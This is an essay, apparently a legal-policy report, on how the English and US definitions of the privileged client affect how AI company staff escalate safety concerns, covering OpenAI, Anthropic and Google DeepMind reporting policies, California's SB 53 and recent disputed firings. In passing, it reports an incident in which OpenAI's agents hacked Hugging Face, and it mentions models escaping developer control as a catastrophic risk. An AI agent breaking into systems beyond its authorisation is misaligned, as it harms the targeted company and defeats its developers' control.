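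The case is stronger for a privilege covering the investigation after a released model has caused harm. Engineers could write down what they think went wrong and send it to whoever can repair it, and a court would not have to ask whether they belonged to the client group. But the claimant would lose the company's frankest analysis and would depend on the prompts, outputs and logs that the company had to disclose. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods concede that when a company collects its own evidence, any test it did not run and any data it did not keep are lost. An AI version of the privilege would therefore need rules, in force before anything went wrong, on what the company must record.

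## How does the client test affect the escalation of safety concerns?

The definition of the client affects who outside the company can later read what an engineer wrote about a safety concern, and that may affect whom the company wants her to tell. Neither the English nor the American definition stops her from taking the concern to her managers, the company's lawyers or the board. There is no public evidence that either definition has affected how any AI company handled a safety concern. At OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the publicly known channels lead mostly to managers, compliance staff or a designated executive, and reports to them would rarely be privileged under either definition.

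### OpenAI's two routes

OpenAI has the most detailed public policy. Its Raising Concerns Policy (OpenAI, 2026) sets separate routes for reporting misconduct and AI safety concerns. An employee can report misconduct to several teams, including Legal. For a safety concern, OpenAI prefers her to start with "normal business channels", such as launch discussions. If she is uncomfortable with that or thinks the issue needs more attention, she can go to the Compliance team or use the Integrity Line, a Compliance-run hotline that accepts anonymous reports. The policy does not list Legal as an option for raising a safety concern outside normal channels.

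Compliance then consults people who know the subject and decides whether the right decision-makers have enough information. If they don't, it can take the concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group (which reviews the risks of new models), or the board's Safety and Security Committee. The policy leaves that choice to Compliance, so an employee can't be sure that her concern will reach a director. Serious misconduct may go to the board's Audit Committee.

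OpenAI's categories of safety concerns and misconduct overlap. It lists non-compliance with its published safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, as an example of a safety concern, but treats an intentional breach of its AI safety policies as misconduct. An engineer who finds that a release would break the framework may not know whether the breach is intentional.

Whether a concern is handled as misconduct or as a safety issue could affect privilege. A credible misconduct report leads to interviews and a finding on whether someone broke the law or a company policy. OpenAI (2026) named Legal among the teams that handle such reports when it announced the policy. If lawyers run the investigation to advise the company, a US federal court might protect much of it. OpenAI says the safety route is not "a formal investigation" and is meant to improve safety decisions. A court would probably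 see that as a business purpose, so the company would struggle to claim privilege over the review, whoever took part in it.

OpenAI's earlier policy gave lawyers a larger role. In December 2025, Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticised that policy because its reporting channels ran through the legal team, which would also have to respond on the company's behalf. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports AI company staff, had made the same complaint to OpenAI. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) welcomed the larger role for Compliance, but found it unclear how independent that team is from Legal and from executives.

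### What Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published

Anthropic has published a policy for reporting suspected non-compliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), these reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, then Jared Kaplan, or to Anthropic's president if they concern the officer. Staff can report anonymously through an outside service. Anthropic handled other misconduct under policies it had not published.

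Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes two further channels, an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services and a general forum for suggesting safety improvements. None of the three is obviously a channel for seeking legal advice. An engineer who tells the Responsible Scaling Officer about a failed test is asking a senior colleague to check whether the company is keeping its commitments. If he then asks counsel whether the release would be unlawful, his question can be privileged, though in England only if he belongs to the client group.

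Google DeepMind's staff come under Google's general code of conduct, which tells employees to contact their manager, human resources, the Ethics & Business Integrity team or the Alphabet Helpline. They can also write to the Audit Committee of Alphabet's board, but the code offers that route for misconduct by the chief executive, the chief executive's direct reports or a senior vice president. That may exclude a failed safety test, which is not in itself misconduct, at least until someone decides to ignore it.

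In a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), Google said that several internal policies, which outsiders can't read, also cover whistleblowing. It listed the legal department and board members among those who accept reports, and said that staff could go to regulators if the company missed its deadlines for responding. Alphabet did not answer Transformer's questions about publishing its AI whistleblowing policies. AIWI's December 2025 review found that xAI, Meta and Mistral, like Google DeepMind, had published either nothing or only fragments.

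A standing instruction to take certain results to counsel would strengthen a company's privilege claim in a US court. Outsiders can't tell whether an unpublished policy contains such an instruction or merely lists Legal as one of several places to complain.

It is also unclear how much power the people at the end of these routes have, so a concern could reach the right committee and still change nothing. Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) names an internal Launch Review forum that approves Google DeepMind's model releases. But the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found it unclear which Google DeepMind body could halt a release without the executives' agreement. The index also recommended that OpenAI end its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group.

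### Why a company might send concerns to its lawyers

Lawyers can often ask what went wrong without creating a record that opponents can read, though they have less protection in England than in a US federal court. An executive may be more willing to authorise a thorough inquiry if it has this protection.

Lawyers may also see a legal duty that an engineer would miss. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, requires a developer to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. An engineer investigating a strange failure may not realise that the reporting period has begun.

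American lawyers also have a professional duty, known as "reporting up", to take some problems to more senior people in the company they represent. Rule 1.13 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules, which states adopt in their own versions, applies when a company's lawyer knows that someone there is breaking the law, or intends to, in a matter related to the lawyer's work. If the breach is likely to harm the company substantially, the lawyer must normally refer it to a higher authority in the company and, if necessary, to the highest one, usually the board.

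The duty to report under Rule 1.13 protects the company. It applies only when the lawyer knows of a breach of law, or of a legal duty owed to the company, and only injury to the company counts. If counsel learns that a new model sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, but no law forbids its release, the rule doesn't require her to tell the board, although she may well decide to.

SB 53 probably makes the duty relevant more often. A large developer that fails to follow its own published framework now breaks California law, so a failed safety test that once raised only a policy question can now raise a legal one. The law caps penalties at $1 million per violation, which would hardly count as substantial injury to a company with billions in revenue. Counsel would also have to consider lawsuits after a dangerous release, which could cost far more.

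If the board ignores a clear breach of law, the Model Rule lets the lawyer disclose it outside the company in limited circumstances. California's version does not, so a lawyer there would need to rely on a separate, narrow exception for preventing a crime likely to kill or seriously injure someone.

England has no rule setting out the same steps. A solicitor must tell the client about information material to the matter she is working on, with some exceptions. She must also act with integrity, and if her professional principles conflict, those that protect the wider public interest take precedence over the client's interests. An in-house solicitor who learns that a manager is hiding a serious breach would struggle to meet these standards if she told only that manager.

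The client test doesn't determine how far up the company a solicitor must take a safety concern. Her client is the company as a whole, even though only certain people count as speaking for it for the purposes of privilege. If the head of safety and another executive make up the client group for a release, and both want to ignore a failed test, the solicitor still owes her duties to the company and may have to approach the board. Her legal advice to the directors would be privileged, even if the concern first reached her in an unprivileged message from an engineer.

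### The lawyers act for the company

The main objection to this route is that the company's lawyers do not act for the person who raises the concern. They may even have approved the decision she is questioning.

Before interviewing an employee, counsel gives her an Upjohn warning. He tells her that he represents the company, and that the company may waive the privilege and disclose what she says, including to the government, without her consent. He usually also asks her to keep the conversation confidential. Rule 1.13 separately requires a lawyer to explain who his client is when he knows, or should know, that the company's interests conflict with those of the person he is talking to.

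The warning also protects the company. If counsel doesn't give it, an employee may later argue that she reasonably thought counsel was also her lawyer, and try to stop the company from disclosing what she said.

An American warning can mislead an employee in London. In the RBS case, the bank's assurance to its interviewees did not make the interview notes privileged. An accurate English warning would add that an opponent may be able to read the notes unless litigation privilege applies.

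The request for confidentiality covers only the employee's conversation with counsel, but she may think it covers everything she knows about the model, especially if she already worries about confidentiality. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) quotes a survey in which one AI company employee believed that using a government channel would have breached agreements with the employer. Wilson and colleagues note that a US securities rule forbids companies to stop whistleblowers from reporting possible violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

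AIWI quotes the National Whistleblower Center's advice that insiders should generally avoid internal channels, especially those handled by company lawyers, because the lawyers must act for the company and need not pass complaints to the government. This describes the lawyers' role fairly, but the advice is less useful to someone who wants to stop a launch in two days. Counsel can reach the chief executive within an hour, whereas a regulator may take weeks to understand the test.

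AIWI also reports that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had first reported internally. This figure does not show how often internal reports lead to retaliation, because most whistleblowers report internally first anyway, and employers can retaliate only against people they suspect of reporting something.

Another risk is that an engineer asks whether a model is safe and counsel instead answers whether the company can defend releasing it. If her manager then hears only that "legal has approved it", people may drop the safety question without answering it. The advice can also change when people pass it on, as Mira Murati's account of an OpenAI release suggests.

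At General Motors, lawyers knew about a safety problem that did not reach the top of the company. In early 2014, the company recalled about 2.6 million cars because their ignition switches could slip out of position while the car was moving, which could cut the engine and disable the airbags. Its engineers had dealt with complaints about the switch for about a decade, and its in-house lawyers had handled claims over fatal crashes. Michael Millikin, the general counsel, told a Senate committee that he had learned of the defect only in February 2014.

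In federal cases during those years, *Upjohn* protected what General Motors employees told company counsel. Privilege may help lawyers learn about a problem, but it doesn't ensure that they recognise how serious it is or tell anyone senior. A company that relies on its lawyers to escalate concerns needs rules about what they must pass on and to whom.

### California's internal channel

SB 53 requires large AI developers to have an internal channel for certain safety concerns. The requirement applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that have annual revenue above $500 million. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI among the developers that Californian and EU safety rules govern.

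According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the channel is mainly for "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who tests models for dangerous abilities almost certainly qualifies. A product manager may not, and contractors generally don't, although AI companies often hire them to test models. The institute thinks any employee can probably use the channel to report a breach of law.

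Under SB 53, a covered employee must be able to report anonymously if she believes in good faith that the company's activities create a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk", or that the company has breached the law's transparency rules. A risk is catastrophic only if a model is likely enough to contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, and to do so in one of a few ways, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

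SB 53 requires the company to send monthly updates to the employee who made the report, so she can judge whether anyone is dealing with her concern. The company must also inform its board of the reports and its responses every quarter, which gives directors information that doesn't depend on one manager's decision to tell them. This makes SB 53 a more reliable way to reach the board than OpenAI's policy, where that step is discretionary.

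OpenAI's published policy includes the anonymous hotline, but AIWI found no commitment to monthly updates or quarterly reports to officers and directors, and no separate procedure for misconduct by senior leaders. OpenAI may do all of this in practice. However, its policy lets any employee use the hotline for safety concerns, which is more than the law seems to require.

### Is a report through the channel privileged?

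Legal advice privilege probably does not cover most safety concerns that employees raise through an internal reporting channel. An employee who uses the channel is warning the company about a danger, as California law entitles her to do. She may not want a lawyer's opinion, and at OpenAI her report would go to Compliance. Even a court that treats her as the client would ask whether she wrote to get legal advice for the company.

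Anonymity makes privilege still harder to claim, because the company would have to prove the purpose of a message whose author it can't identify. It might not even be able to show that the author was an employee. The wording could help if the message asks a legal question, such as "Would releasing this model breach our framework under SB 53?", particularly if the hotline sends such questions to counsel. But a message such as "The model gave my test team working instructions for a weapon" reports a safety problem without asking for legal advice.

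If counsel investigates a reported safety concern to advise the company on its duties under SB 53, its notes and conclusions have a good claim to privilege in a US federal court, as KBR's did even though regulations required its investigation. A court would still have to separate counsel's work from the technical review the company needed anyway.

In England, legal advice privilege would not cover the engineer's report, however she worded it, unless she belonged to the client group.

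Privilege shouldn't prevent the company from telling its directors about the investigation, since they can normally see its legal advice. Counsel could attach that advice to the quarterly summary, and the company could remove it if an opponent later obtained the summary.

The monthly updates are harder to get right. The company would reveal no legal advice by telling the employee that it has interviewed the testing team and postponed the release. But a cautious lawyer may reduce the update to "we have reviewed your concern and taken appropriate steps", much as lawyers avoided detailed written findings after data breaches. The employee then can't judge whether the company understood her concern, and may take it to the state because she wrongly thinks that nobody has acted. This is a prediction, since there is no public record yet of how companies word these updates.

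SB 53 may also have made it easier to claim privilege over safety discussions in the United States. Before the law, whether a release complied with a voluntary framework was mostly a question of company policy and reputation. Now it can be a question of legal obligation, so an engineer who asks counsel whether she should stop a release under the published framework has a more obviously legal reason for asking. A law meant to increase disclosure could therefore strengthen the company's argument for withholding her message, although the test results would remain unprivileged.

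### Whether telling a lawyer counts as whistleblowing

An engineer's legal protection from retaliation does not depend on whether her message is privileged. The rules on retaliation and the rules on privilege also define the right recipient differently.

California's general whistleblower law protects an employee who reports a suspected breach of law to someone with authority over her, or to another employee with authority to investigate or correct it. In-house counsel would often fit that description. SB 53 is narrower for a catastrophic risk that involves no breach of law, because an internal recipient without authority over her must be another covered employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem.

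A lawyer who advises on contracts may have neither kind of authority. A lawyer who helps manage the company's response to critical incidents might count as a covered employee, but the institute says the definition is unclear and a court may have to settle it. So the engineer's private message to counsel might be privileged under *Upjohn* but fall outside SB 53's protection from retaliation. She is safer if she sends the same facts to her manager or uses the official channel.

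The standard for using the channel also differs from the standard for protection. An employee can submit a report in good faith, but to sue for retaliation she must also have had "reasonable cause to believe" that there was a danger or a breach of law. If she reports honestly but on weak evidence, she could have no protection against retaliation if the company identifies her.

AIWI points out that, under the Supreme Court's ruling in *Digital Realty*, the anti-retaliation provisions of the federal Dodd-Frank Act do not cover someone who reports only inside the company and not to the SEC. Telling only company counsel about a possible fraud on investors would therefore not qualify someone for that protection, however senior the lawyer.

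### What she can still report outside the company

Involving lawyers does not make an engineer's own knowledge of the facts privileged. She can still testify that a model failed 14 of 200 attempts, even if her discussion of it with counsel is protected.

An employee who goes to a regulator has good reason to describe what she saw the model do and leave out what the lawyers said about it. The privilege belongs to the company, so she can't waive it, and a law that protects reports of danger does not necessarily entitle her to disclose legal advice. She can show the regulator where to look by reporting that the model failed and the company released it anyway. Adding that counsel told the company the release was unlawful may be more damaging to the company, but it is likely to start a dispute over privilege and possibly over her own conduct.

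That distinction can be hard to maintain. If she first learned from a lawyer's memo that another team's test had failed, her knowledge comes from a privileged document, even though the test result is a fact. She would do better to identify the test and let the regulator ask for the logs than to send the memo.

Confidentiality agreements and trade secret law raise separate problems. Wilson and colleagues explain that the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act protects certain disclosures of trade secrets to a government official or an attorney, but not to the press or the public. They add that the finding that a model is dangerous may not be a trade secret, even if the testing method is. OpenAI tells its staff they may report concerns to outside authorities without notifying the company first.

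The engineer can also hire her own lawyer. She is then the client, so what she tells the lawyer in order to get legal advice can be privileged in both England and the United States, and the privilege belongs to her. Before copying any messages from company counsel, she should ask her lawyer whether she is allowed to.

A narrow client test can help an employee who has raised a concern. Suppose a company ignores the engineer's message to counsel, releases the model and later dismisses her. She claims the company punished her for speaking up, and it replies that she never raised the issue clearly. In England, she could usually use her message as evidence, because legal advice privilege doesn't cover it. In a US federal court, the company might try to exclude the same message by claiming privilege. She could still prove through other evidence that she had raised the concern, which is another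 reason to report it through an ordinary channel as well.

The company's investigation could cause a similar dispute. AIWI criticises OpenAI's policy for not ruling out privilege claims over discussions of reports and investigations. Those discussions might show whether managers thought the concern was justified before they dismissed the employee who raised it. The company would have less freedom to withhold them if it relied on the investigation in its defence, since it can't use the findings as evidence of its fairness and also hide how it reached them. English legal advice privilege would protect fewer of the interview notes, but litigation privilege could cover notes made once a claim from her was reasonably in contemplation.

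### What the public record of disputes shows

In the best-known recent dispute over escalation at an AI company, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the researchers said the company had punished them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI denied this and said they had mishandled sensitive information.

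Turner, Scorah and Koch (2026) give more detail and side with the researchers in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*. Korbak had been a contact for an outside evaluator investigating an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Balesni said he was told that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said that she accidentally opened an executive's email because an IT error had left her with access, and that she reported it within minutes. Koch leads AIWI, which campaigns for whistleblowers, and OpenAI disputes the central allegation, so the researchers' account does not settle why they lost their jobs.

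Both sides describe a dispute over trust and sharing information outside approved channels. Neither side's published explanation depends on whether a researcher could speak to company counsel under privilege. The firings might still discourage other staff from raising concerns, as the researchers say they will, but the client test would not be the cause.

An earlier case also involves a public dispute about the reason for a dismissal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said her departure had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

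The reasons AI staff give for staying silent also concern matters other than privilege. One employee quoted by Wilson and colleagues expected "subtle, indirect consequences" from using official channels. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. Many of the risks that worried them were not illegal, so ordinary whistleblower laws did not help. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* recounts how Kokotajlo, one of the signatories, had refused to sign an exit agreement with OpenAI that barred criticism, at the risk of losing shares worth nearly $2 million. Compared with that risk, the chance that an opponent might one day read a message to counsel seems a small deterrent.

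This evidence is biased toward disputes that became public because someone spoke out or sued. A lawyer's advice to telephone instead of writing would leave little trace, and privilege itself could hide it. The lack of a known case is therefore weak evidence that the client test has no effect, though it is a good reason not to blame the test for failures that have simpler explanations.

If the client test affects escalation, the US and English versions may lead companies to route concerns differently. Under *Upjohn*, an engineer's message to Legal may be privileged, but her message to Compliance usually can't be. A US company that fears lawsuits therefore has some reason to tell staff to take bad news to the lawyers first. In England, a company has more reason to send her concern through someone in the client group.

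Either habit could delay or distort a concern. In the American version, an engineer's concern goes through lawyers before it reaches the people who can repair the model, while in the English version it goes through a manager before it reaches the lawyers. Contrary to the American prediction, OpenAI's 2026 policy moved safety concerns towards Compliance, even though *Upjohn* gives a company reason to prefer Legal. AIWI's criticism, the new Californian law and OpenAI's own priorities could all have influenced that choice, and the policy does not list privilege as a reason.
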